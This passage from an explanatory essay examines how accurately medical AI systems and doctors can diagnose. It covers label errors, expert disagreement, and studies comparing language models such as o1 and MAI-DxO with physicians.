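The short-range figures partly reflect diagnosis rather than prognosis. Shmatko and colleagues note that the next entry in a record often follows from an acute illness or a more precise diagnosis of an existing one. A person's last entries often include a deadly disease, so the 0.97 for death doesn't mean that the model can predict years ahead who will die. In one case, a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer raised the estimated death rate almost ten thousandfold.

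Accuracy also fell slightly when the researchers tested Delphi-2M on data from another country. With a one-year gap between the last available record and the predicted diagnoses, its average AUC was 0.69 in Britain and 0.67 among 1.93 million Danes, whose data had not been used to train it. The Danish records contained no information about weight, smoking or drinking, which may explain some of the drop.

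Over long periods, age and sex supply most of the predictive power. Shmatko and colleagues had the model simulate the later lives of over 60,000 people from their records up to age 60. The simulated diagnoses were correct 17% of the time in the first year and less than 14% after 20 years. Using only age and sex gave 12–13%. Even a perfect model would score low on this test because each simulation is a random draw, just as rolling one fair die correctly predicts the roll of another only one time in six. But the shrinking lead over age and sex suggests that old medical records lose much of their predictive value.

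Delphi-2M may not have reached the limit of what medical histories can predict. The developers found that models with about 2 million parameters (adjustable numbers) worked best and that larger ones would need more data, so the size of the data set limits this approach. Delphi-2M did about as well as established risk scores for heart disease and dementia, but again, a tie between methods doesn't prove that they have reached a limit.

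New measurements offer clearer gains. Delphi-2M, which uses a person's entire medical history, predicted diabetes less well than HbA1c, a single blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. HealthFormer, a model from April 2026, uses detailed physiological measurements of over 15,000 people. According to *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026), it improved prediction for 27 of 30 diseases and causes of death and beat established clinical scores in every comparison. But those scores are a modest standard. The Gail model, the older breast cancer score in the table, was barely better than chance, so even a large lead over it is weak evidence that a model is near the limit of what can be predicted.

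### Signals that doctors cannot see

A test result can contain information that no human has learned to read. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, the back of the eye. It could distinguish men's photographs from women's with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors had not known that the pictures revealed a person's sex. Researchers who estimated the limit from doctors' guesses would have put it close to chance. The network's AUC for predicting major heart problems, which had not yet happened when the photographs were taken, was only 0.70.

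Electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, also contain hidden signals. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes, so a patient who has it may still have a normal ECG. In 2019 Zachi Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reported that a neural network could identify patients with atrial fibrillation from ECGs that showed a normal rhythm, with an AUC of 0.87. A newer model can flag later brain, lung and kidney diseases from a standard ECG, according to *AI predicts multiple diseases from standard ECGs* (2026), on the health news site Yesil Science. A news summary is much weaker evidence than the two earlier studies.

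These cases show that agreement among experts, even at very low accuracy, can reflect a shared blind spot, but they don't show that every task has a hidden signal. A model may also pick up a pattern that has nothing to do with the body. Delphi-2M predicted blood poisoning at eight times the usual rate for people with any other hospital record. Some of these people were probably sicker. But hospitals make 93% of these diagnoses, and UK Biobank lacks hospital data for some participants, so the model had partly learned whose hospital records were available. Such a pattern improves the score in one data set and may be useless elsewhere.

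### Patients who were never tested

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know who was ill, and doctors often find this out only for the patients they decide to test. Suppose 200 people with similar records come to an emergency department. Doctors test 100 of them for a blocked heart artery and find 30 blockages, but researchers can't tell from these results how many of the other 100 had one. If only 10 did, the doctors noticed something useful that the records left out, such as how ill a patient looked. If 30 did, the doctors chose no better than at random and missed 30 patients with blockages.

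Counting untested patients as healthy makes the problem worse. A model that correctly flags an ill patient who was never tested is then scored as wrong, and the doctor who sent that patient home is scored as right. A model trained on such data also learns whom doctors tend to test, which is not the same as who is ill.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a 2019 working paper that later appeared in a journal in 2022, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer studied how doctors test for heart attacks. They used an algorithm to estimate each patient's risk, then compared its estimates with the doctors' decisions and the patients' later health. They found that doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from the test. Doctors also failed to test patients whose risk was predictably high, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died.

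Patients' later health alone can't show whether doctors were wrong not to test them, because the doctors may have had good reasons, such as another terminal illness. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore compared shifts on which doctors tested many patients with shifts on which they tested far fewer. Patients don't choose a shift by its testing rate, so those who arrive on different shifts should be similar on average. If doctors on low-testing shifts left out only patients who didn't need the test, high-risk patients would do equally well on every shift. High-risk patients did worse on low-testing shifts, which confirmed that doctors were leaving out patients who needed the test.

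The two researchers suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. If so, the doctors' predictions were much less accurate than their information allowed. The study doesn't show how close the algorithm came to the best accuracy possible.

Selective testing also distorts the AUC, making a model look worse when doctors are better at ruling people out. In the earlier example with three groups, a perfect model had an AUC of 0.77. If doctors rightly never test the people with no risk, the tested patients all have risks of 5% or 15%, and the same model's AUC is 0.64.

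Even with a complete set of test results, researchers must decide what to count as illness. In the lecture slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer asks which recorded variable an algorithm should predict when its target is a blocked artery. It could be a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, or a particular change in the ECG. A patient can have one without the other, so an algorithm's measured accuracy depends partly on which one the researchers choose.

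## What if the expert answers used for grading are wrong?

Researchers grade a diagnostic system against a *reference standard*, the answer they treat as correct for each case. It may be a biopsy result, one specialist's opinion or a panel's majority vote. Experts often disagree about these answers, so some must be wrong. These *label errors* usually lower the scores of accurate judges, and they can raise the score of a system that repeats the experts' mistakes.

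### How much do experts disagree?

A biopsy is one of the most trusted reference standards, but a pathologist still has to interpret the tissue. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a 2015 study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies gave the same diagnosis as an expert panel in 75.3% of all cases and 48% of cases of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer). In work cited by *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who examined the same breast tissue twice, six months apart, repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of early cancers confined to the milk ducts, and 53% of cases of atypia.

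Labels that no expert has checked can be much worse. The large public collections of chest X-rays get most of their labels from software that scans radiologists' written reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to review 120 images from each of two collections. The radiologists agreed with only 49–59% of the labels. In one case, the radiologist who wrote the report had found nothing "to suggest pneumonia", but the software recorded pneumonia. The sample contained equal numbers of six labels, including rare ones, so the error rate in the full collections may differ. The two reviewers disagreed with each other on a fifth of the labels.

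HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI published in 2025, provides the largest of these data sets on disagreement. Physicians judged whether a chatbot's response met a criterion, such as one about emergency referrals or asking for missing information. Each combination of a response and a criterion is one case. The 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases and disagreed in 22.5% of the cases.

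This figure depends on the number of graders, and 94% of the cases had only two. If a share p of physicians would say yes to a case, two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and three are not unanimous with probability 3p(1 − p). So with three graders per case, the same physicians would have split on about a third of the cases.

### Where the disagreement in HealthBench comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 2.4% of the variance in the yes-or-no judgments to differences in leniency between physicians and 15.8% to differences between criteria. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case.

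Only part of the 81.8% is disagreement between physicians. The statistical model has no separate term for the case, so this share also includes real differences in quality that every physician can see, as when they all pass a good response and fail a bad one. Two judgments of the same case differ about 22% of the time, which implies a variance of 0.11 within cases, compared with a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up roughly 61% of the total variance, including the 2.4% from leniency. About 23 points of the 81.8% come from differences between cases that physicians agree on.

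Almost nothing that Borgohain and Mariathas tested predicted which cases graders would disagree on. The criterion explained only 4–7% of the disagreement. No two medical specialties differed significantly, and removing the votes of seven unusual graders changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

Missing information was one of the few factors associated with disagreement between graders. For 8,526 cases, physicians had separately recorded what kind of uncertainty the user's question involved. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of the cases in which the question was unclear or lacked context, compared with 13.2% of the cases without uncertainty, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. When the medicine itself was ambiguous, they disagreed on 13.4% of cases, not detectably more often than without uncertainty (an odds ratio of 1.01).

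The physicians were grading responses rather than diagnosing patients, so this result doesn't show that doctors agree about ambiguous illnesses. They may find it easy to agree that a response should admit uncertainty. The result does suggest that test designers could avoid some disagreement by supplying the missing facts. The gain might be small, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may be *judgment noise* within one person, as with the pathologists who changed their minds, but this can't be checked because no physician graded the same HealthBench case twice.

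### Why agreement between experts is not a ceiling

Borgohain and Mariathas describe physicians' disagreement as a "structural ceiling on performance". *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) reports a similar suggestion about software that outlines moles and other skin marks. By this argument, if experienced dermatologists disagree about 10% of an image, one can't reasonably expect software to agree with more than 90% of any reference outline.

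The argument is flawed because agreement isn't the same as accuracy. Experts may disagree because some of them miss something, like the faint sign of cancer in the earlier example, and that doesn't limit the accuracy of a judge who misses nothing.

A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. Suppose each expert is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent. Two experts agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the cases. A judge who is always right agrees with any one expert on 80% of the cases and with the majority of five experts on 94%.

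Experts can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a blind spot. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, therefore argues that a score of 94% against expert labels measures agreement with a professional standard, not the share of patients the system is right about. Labels set by majority vote also don't show how many cases were borderline.

### How label errors can reverse a ranking

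Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no cases, and the reference answer is wrong for 10 of them. A doctor gets 12 cases wrong, including 5 of the mislabeled ones. The other 7 mistakes are on the 90 correctly labeled cases, so the doctor matches the label on 83 of those. The doctor also gets credit for the 5 mislabeled cases, because the labelers made the same mistake, and scores 88.

An AI system gets 5% of cases wrong, and its errors are independent of the labelers' errors. On average, it agrees with 85.5 of the 90 correct labels and 0.5 of the 10 wrong ones, so its expected score is 86. The AI makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the doctor but gets a lower score.

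The doctor benefits from having made the same mistakes as the labelers. This is likely in practice, because doctors learn from similar textbooks and the same misleading signs can fool all of them. If the labels are wrong on a share e of the cases, the judge on a share a, and both on a share b, then for yes-or-no questions

agreement = 1 − e − a + 2b.

Each percentage point of shared error adds two points to the score. The formula gives 1 − 0.10 − 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.88 for the doctor and 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.86 for the AI. If the labels and the system are each wrong on 30% of the cases, the measured agreement can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on how much their errors overlap.

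A larger test would not correct the ranking. With 10,000 cases of the same kind, the doctor would still lead by two points, and the lead would now be statistically significant.

Label errors can also make an AI system look superhuman. Suppose developers train a second system on labels from the same source, and it learns to repeat all 10 of the labelers' mistakes and makes 5 of its own. It is right on 85 cases, three fewer than the doctor, but scores 95 because the 10 repeated mistakes match the labels and count as correct.

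| Judge | Cases right | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 88 | 88 |
| AI with independent errors | 95 | 86 |
| AI that repeats the labelers' mistakes | 85 | 95 |
| Perfect judge | 100 | 90 |

The second system even scores higher than the perfect judge. A score above 90 would therefore be a warning sign, but only someone who knew that a tenth of the labels were wrong would recognize it.

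A system can learn label errors only if they follow a pattern. It can't predict a random typing mistake from an X-ray, but if labelers regularly mistake a harmless shadow for pneumonia, it can learn to do the same. Rafferty and Rajan warn that neural networks are especially prone to this. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* describes the extreme case, in which one pathologist labels both the training and the test cases. The system may then pick up that pathologist's habits, which limits its ability to outperform the pathologist and can make it perform poorly elsewhere.

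### The coin-toss model

Disagreement within a panel also limits the score an expert can expect. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat an expert's answer as a biased coin toss. If three of five panel members chose the majority answer, they assume another expert has a 60% chance of choosing it too. Even an excellent doctor's expected accuracy on such cases is therefore 60%, only 10 points better than random guessing.

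On 100 such cases, the doctor's chance of scoring at least 80 is about 1 in 60,000. If nine out of ten experts agree on each case, the chance is 99%. The model assumes that the reference answer is the panel's majority vote, that the doctor resembles the panel members, and that answers to different cases are independent. It also assumes that experts in general are split in the same proportions as the small panel.

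Rare findings make expert performance look even worse on some measures. Suppose the panel's majority sees a certain disease in 10 of 1,000 X-rays, and another radiologist agrees with the majority 90% of the time. The radiologist will flag 9 of those 10, but also 99 of the other 990, so only 8% of the flags will count as correct.

Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays from a Stanford hospital. A panel of five radiologists provided the reference answers, and three other radiologists read the same images. Averaged over nine findings, the three radiologists' accuracy was 0.95 where the panel was unanimous and 0.63 where it split three to two. The model predicts accuracies of nearly 1 and 0.60.

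The researchers also tested four AI models from Google and OpenAI. Newer models have since replaced them, but the results still show what the labels do to a comparison. One task was to say whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker:

| Panel's vote | X-rays | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
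| 3 to 2 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The AI models were 26 points behind the radiologists on X-rays where the panel was unanimous, but only 5 to 7 points behind on the most disputed ones. On another measure, the F1 score, the models beat the radiologists on those disputed X-rays. F1 combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive answers that are correct. A test consisting mainly of disputed cases would have made weak models look like experts. It could also have ranked the models wrongly, since the older Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on the disputed cases.

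The enlarged-heart example, one of the paper's most striking, is less reliable. Gemini 3 had an F1 score of 0.66 on all the X-rays, close to the radiologists' 0.68. On the unanimous ones, it scored 0.35 and the radiologists scored 0.70. But only about 6 of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few patients could account for much of that gap. The model's accuracy was only 7 points lower than the radiologists'.

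The same pattern appears in dermatology. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) counted an answer as correct if the reference diagnosis was among the first three suggestions. In one set of patients, dermatologists beat the AI by 92% to 82% when a panel of three was unanimous, but the AI led by 63% to 62% when all three panel members disagreed. In a second set, the dermatologists' lead shrank from 23 points to 11.

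Elangovan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that on cases with 60% agreement, any judge, human or machine, has an expected accuracy of 60%. Their model describes a typical expert, not the best possible judge. Suppose 60% of radiologists would give one answer to an X-ray and 40% the other. Most members of a panel of five will choose the more common answer 68% of the time, so a system that always gives that answer will score 68%. A single radiologist will score about 54%, because both the radiologist and the panel sometimes choose the less common answer. The system can therefore beat individual radiologists on disputed cases by learning what most radiologists would answer. This advantage is not just luck, but it doesn't show that the system knows more about the disease.

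### A precedent from translation

Graders can also miss real differences because they see too little of the work. In March 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English, a claim that *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) later reassessed. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defines parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time.

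Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare the same system's output with the human translations. When the translators judged how well single sentences conveyed the original meaning, they preferred the human version in 86 of the 189 comparisons that weren't ties, still not a significant difference. When they judged whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of 178, a significant majority. They preferred the quality of the English in the human version for both sentences and articles.

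Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, and in one article it gave the same app three different names, including "Twitter Move Car" and "WeChat mobile". A grader who sees only one sentence can't notice errors like this. The study was small, with four translators judging meaning and four judging the English, and agreement between them was low. Even so, Microsoft's claim depended heavily on who graded the translations and how much of the text they read.

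### Biopsies and later outcomes

The most obvious remedy for unreliable opinions is a better test. If radiologists disagree about a lump on a scan, a biopsy may show whether it is cancer. This assumes that the sample contains the diseased tissue and that the pathologist reads it correctly. Assuming a correct reading is reasonable for most invasive breast cancers but not for atypia. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) reports that experts in dermatology agree only moderately even when they examine tissue under a microscope.

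In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six specialists looked at tissue from 73 growths and had to distinguish a type of skin cancer from a common kind of wart. They were unanimous on 43 and evenly split on 5. In four cases, most chose the wart although the reference diagnosis was cancer, and the votes alone can't show which diagnosis was right.

Some diseases have no single best test. *The problem with the ‘truth’* points out that in endometriosis, where tissue like the womb's lining grows outside the womb, scans, surgery and tissue samples often give different answers.

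Researchers can also wait to see what happens to the patient. A tumor that becomes obvious a year after a supposedly normal scan suggests the radiologist missed it. This method assumes that the disease was already present when the scan was taken and that it will become detectable within the follow-up period. Treatment can also prevent the outcome that would have confirmed the diagnosis. Biopsies and follow-up records may exist only for the patients doctors chose to investigate.

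### Adjudication

Where no better test exists, researchers often ask a third expert to settle disagreements between two others. Suppose each expert is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no cases, independently of the others. The first two disagree on 18% of cases, and the third is wrong on a tenth of those, or 1.8% of all cases. The first two are both wrong on another 1%, which the third never checks because they agree. The share of wrong labels therefore falls from 10% with one expert to 2.8%.

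This large improvement depends on the errors being independent. If a misleading sign fools every expert on the same 10% of cases, they never disagree, so the third expert is never consulted and 10% of the labels are still wrong.

A discussion among experts may produce a better answer than a vote if one of them noticed something the others missed, but it may also favor the view of the most senior or confident person. Elangovan and colleagues recommend treating the third expert's answer as one more opinion, since another adjudicator might have decided differently.

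### Inferring the hidden truth from several raters

A majority vote counts every expert equally. In 1979 Dawid, whose work on individual risk came up earlier, and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each expert is, without knowing the correct answers:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer to each case.
2. Estimate how often each expert says yes when the provisional answer is yes, and how often when it is no.
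3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of a yes for each case, giving more weight to the more reliable experts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method concludes that expert A is right 95% of the time and experts B and C are each right 70% of the time. On a case where yes and no are equally likely beforehand, A says yes and the others say no. The odds of a yes are

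(0.95/0.05) × (0.30/0.70)² ≈ 3.5,

or a probability of about 78%, so the method overrules the majority. A related method called STAPLE combines experts' outlines of a lesion or tumor in the same spirit.

The method assumes that experts' errors are independent given the true answer. If B and C trained together and learned the same wrong rule, their constant agreement makes them look reliable. The method may then rate A as less reliable for disagreeing with them, even when A is right.

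It also assumes that an expert's error rate depends only on the true category, so that an expert is as likely to miss an obvious tumor as a faint one. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) makes the same assumption when it simulates nine dermatologists' answers for each of about 25,000 skin images. The paper calls this "a deliberate simplification", made because nobody has published readings of those images by several dermatologists.

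### Keeping the uncertainty in the labels

Researchers can also grade a system without deciding on one correct answer. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) used photographs of skin problems for which several dermatologists had each ranked possible diagnoses. The usual procedure gives a first choice a weight of 1, a second choice 1/2 and a third choice 1/3, then adds up the weights for each diagnosis. It treats the diagnosis with the highest total as correct, even if the second-highest total is almost as high.

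Stutz and colleagues instead generated 1,000 sets of weights compatible with the dermatologists' answers. They graded each system against the top diagnosis in every set and averaged its scores. For one photograph, the top diagnosis was a harmless growth of blood vessels in some sets and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in others. A system that listed both among its three suggestions got almost full credit. Another system left out melanoma and scored 70% or 52%, depending on which of two statistical models generated the weights.

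The top diagnosis was in considerable doubt for at least a quarter of the photographs. A system's overall accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points depending on the set of weights, and the usual procedure typically overestimated it. Such a test may not show which of two systems is better if their accuracy differs by a point or two.

Researchers using the method must choose how much to trust the dermatologists, and nobody knows how much trust is right. If they trust them completely, all the sets of weights are the same and the uncertainty disappears. Stutz and colleagues also acknowledge that even an unlimited number of dermatologists would not guarantee the right probabilities if the statistical model is wrong. When only a few dermatologists review each case, vote shares have the same sampling problem that biases estimates of the Bayes error. Reweighting also cannot restore a diagnosis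 that all the dermatologists missed.

### Reporting results by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for unanimous and disputed cases, especially when the experts score poorly overall. This requires several independent opinions on each case and assumes that unanimous answers are usually correct.

The approach is good at exposing weak systems, as it did with the support devices, but it is much less useful for showing that a system is better than experts. Experts do well on unanimous cases by definition, so a radiologist who scores 0.98 leaves almost no room for a better score. A superhuman system would have its largest advantage on cases that divide or mislead the experts, where the panel's majority is a poor guide to the truth. Checking the system's answers on those cases requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a biopsy.

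### Comparing a system with the spread of experts

Some researchers give up on a reference answer altogether and ask whether a system differs from experts more than experts differ from each other. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, had seven physicians each suggest three diagnoses for 360 medical conversations. In its stricter form, their measure is

average agreement between the system and each expert / average agreement between pairs of experts.

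If the system agrees with the experts 66% of the time and they agree with each other 60% of the time, the result is 1.1. A value above 1 means the system agrees with the experts more often, on average, than they agree with each other.

The more lenient form divides the system's best agreement with any expert by the worst agreement between any two experts. Seven experts form 21 pairs, and only the pair that agrees least counts, so one eccentric physician can make this test very easy to pass. If that pair agrees on 40% of cases, a system that agrees with one expert on 45% and with the others on 30% scores above 1.

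Both forms give a higher score to a system that is closer to the experts. They can identify a system that would fit in on a panel, but not one that is more accurate than the panel. In the earlier example, where experts are right 80% of the time, a perfect judge gets 0.80/0.68, or 1.18. Any system that agrees with the experts equally often gets the same score, including one that has learned some of their mistakes. If the experts share a mistake, a system that avoids it loses points.

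Such comparisons also shouldn't grade experts against answers that their own votes helped decide. Suppose three experts are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each would agree with the majority of the three on 84% of cases, but with the majority of three other such experts on only 74%. An AI system has no vote on the panel, so it would score 10 percentage points lower than an equally good expert who does. Elangovan and colleagues' analysis of about 200,000 mammograms has this flaw. They had no independent reader to compare with the AI, so they reused one of the original doctors' answers, which automatically counted as correct wherever those doctors had agreed.

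The usual solution is to leave one expert out and compare both that expert and the system with the remaining experts. This requires a record of which expert gave which answer, which public data sets don't always include. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 318 cases that three dermatologists had diagnosed, but could reconstruct the three separate opinions for only 78. The dermatologists had been less confident about those 78 cases and had suggested more diagnoses for them than for the other 240, so the comparison used unusually difficult cases.

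## Do AI systems diagnose better than doctors?

In 2026, *Science* published two studies that compared AI systems with doctors, and the AI was more accurate in both. One used the records of real emergency patients as well as published teaching cases. The other simulated the whole diagnostic process, with the AI and the doctors asking questions and ordering tests. The AI did not treat patients in either study, and most of the doctors it was compared with were generalists.

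### Emergency patients in Boston

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested o1, a language model that OpenAI released in December 2024, on 76 emergency room patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers chose them at random from patients who came in during a two-week period and then went to a general ward or intensive care, so the sample excluded anyone sent home. Their preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the method in more detail.

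The model and two experienced internists read the same text from each patient's record at three stages. The internists did not see the patients. At triage, the text was mainly a nurse's notes and the first vital signs. The second stage added the emergency doctor's notes, laboratory results and imaging reports, and the third added doctors' admission notes. At each stage, the model and each internist listed up to five possible diagnoses. A list counted as correct if it contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

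| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model led Physician 1 by nine patients at triage and by two on admission. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at the third. The average lead over the two physicians was 14 points at triage, 15 at the second stage and 7 at the third, although the researchers write that the gap was widest at triage.

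With 76 patients, the margin of error on the model's triage score is about 11 points either way. Two physicians are too few to represent the profession. On admission, their scores differed by 9 points, much more than the model's lead over the better physician.

### What the rise in accuracy implies about the ceiling

The ceiling on accuracy is at least as high as any judge's score, apart from the effects of sampling luck and wrong reference answers. The model succeeded on 67% of the patients at triage, so the triage notes must contain enough information for at least that level of accuracy. Anyone who had tested only the two physicians might have guessed that the ceiling was around 55%. On admission, it was at least 82%.

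We can't tell from the scores how much the ceiling rose between stages. Suppose the triage notes leave ten equally likely diagnoses, so the best list of five is right 50% of the time. If blood tests then rule out four of them, the ceiling rises to 83%. But later notes can also make it easier to recognize a diagnosis that the earlier notes already pointed to. The model's scores would fit equally well with a ceiling of 85% at triage and 90% on admission, in which case the model improved mostly because the later notes took less skill to interpret.

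The later notes also contain other doctors' opinions. A judge could do well by repeating the admitting doctors' assessment in the admission notes, like the forecasters who copy the market price. This may be one reason the physicians nearly caught up. Another is that a better judge can add less once tests have settled most cases.

The emergency results give a minimum for each stage but no maximum, so they can't show that anyone has reached the ceiling. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) nevertheless reports them under a headline that includes the quotation "We're already at the ceiling".

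### Who decided what the patients had?

Two other internists set the reference diagnoses and also graded the lists. They first read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and settled disagreements by discussion. The follow-up visits could reveal some early mistakes, but any list that repeated a remaining mistake would get credit for it. This would be most likely on admission, when the notes contain the treating doctors' conclusions.

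The graders did not know who had written each list and seldom guessed. One answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. They gave the same score, on a scale from 0 to 5, just 54% of the time. Some of their disagreements did not affect the published percentages, which depend only on whether a list scored at least 4.

Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept. Emergency doctors mainly have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and a precise diagnosis can often wait. The test also used only text, while doctors at the bedside can see and hear how distressed a patient is. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, one expert objects that nobody analyzed which patients the model got wrong. Its errors might be concentrated among the elderly or people who don't speak English.

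The journal version also makes a more modest claim. The preprint had "superhuman" in its title and concluded that the model was superhuman in every experiment, while the version in *Science* says that the model outperformed the physicians.

### Published cases

Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1-preview, an early version of the model, on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The result depends on what counts as correct. The model's first suggestion was right in 52% of cases, and its full list of suggestions included the right diagnosis in 78%. The figure rose to 98% when graders also counted diagnoses that were very close or potentially helpful.

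The model might have seen some of these cases in its training data. It scored 79.8% on cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% on later ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but the percentages imply that only 34 cases were from after the cutoff. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +23 points, so memorization could still have raised the earlier score substantially.

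Other experiments used small sets of cases that doctors had answered in earlier studies. On five cases about treatment decisions, the model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary reference materials. On six diagnostic puzzles, the model scored 97% and doctors scored 74%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The model was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diseases that they must not miss.

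In the online comment *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects that most of these experiments compare the AI with doctors who had different cases and different graders. The objection about cases is wrong for the treatment decisions and the diagnostic puzzles, where the model answered the same questions as the doctors. The objection about graders is stronger, because the researchers scored the model's answers separately from the doctors' earlier ones. A difference in strictness could explain part of a gap, though probably not a gap of 55 points.

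AI doesn't do well at listing possible diagnoses in every test. epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) summarizes a study, publicized by the hospital group Mass General Brigham, that tested 21 language models on standardized cases. The models did fairly well at naming the final diagnosis but consistently struggled to list the possibilities that should come first. The two studies used different cases and scoring methods, so they don't directly contradict each other.

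### Microsoft's simulated investigations

Microsoft announced its October 2026 study under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The company's system, MAI-DxO, found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians with textbooks and online references scored 36%. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

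*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint about an earlier version, describes the simulation. The judge starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the whole published case, including the diagnosis, and reveals a finding only when the judge asks for it. Another language model grades the final answer on a five-point scale. An answer counts as correct if it scores at least 4, which means it would lead to largely the same treatment as the published diagnosis.

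MAI-DxO has one language model play five roles, including one that looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and one that questions expensive tests. In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model on its own suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. Within MAI-DxO, the same model asked about hand sanitizer first and got the diagnosis right for $795.

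### How reference materials changed the gap

In the 2025 preprint, MAI-DxO scored about 80% in a standard configuration and 85.5% in its most accurate one. The 21 physicians averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, AI or any other outside source, partly because the published answers are online. The physicians spent an average of 12 minutes on each case, and may have hurried because the researchers asked them to finish as many cases as possible.

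The 2026 study tested physicians with and without references. The physicians scored 22% without references, so the gap was 61 points, almost the same as in the preprint. With references they scored 36%, and the gap was 47 points. If the physicians in the two conditions were otherwise similar, references removed almost a quarter of the gap.

The comparison with references is also fairer. A language model has in effect read the textbooks during training, so a doctor who can't consult them has less information. Even the 36% may underestimate what doctors can do in practice, where they can also ask colleagues, refer patients to specialists and use AI themselves.

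### How the choice of cases affects the scores

The journal's editors choose hard, instructive cases that somebody has solved. Choosing solved cases raises the ceiling, which is the highest accuracy any judge could reach. Suppose doctors eventually find the cause of illness in 70 of 100 puzzling patients. No available test gives a clear answer for the other 30, and even the best judge would be right about only 12 of them. The ceiling is then 82% for all 100 patients, but 100% for a test built from the 70 solved cases. A system that scores 83% on solved cases could therefore do much worse on the next 100 puzzling patients.

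Choosing cases that puzzle doctors also lowers the doctors' scores more than the AI's. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each diagnose about 80% of ordinary patients correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If a test includes only the patients whom the doctor misdiagnosed, the doctor scores 0% and the AI still scores about 80%. The journal's selection is much less extreme, but it also favors the AI. This may help explain why the AI led by 47 points on the journal cases and 33 on the typical emergency cases.

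Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the journal's patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would raise false alarms. A system that always suspects a rare disease can do well on such cases, but in a family practice it would send many healthy people for unnecessary tests.

### Tests that always return an answer

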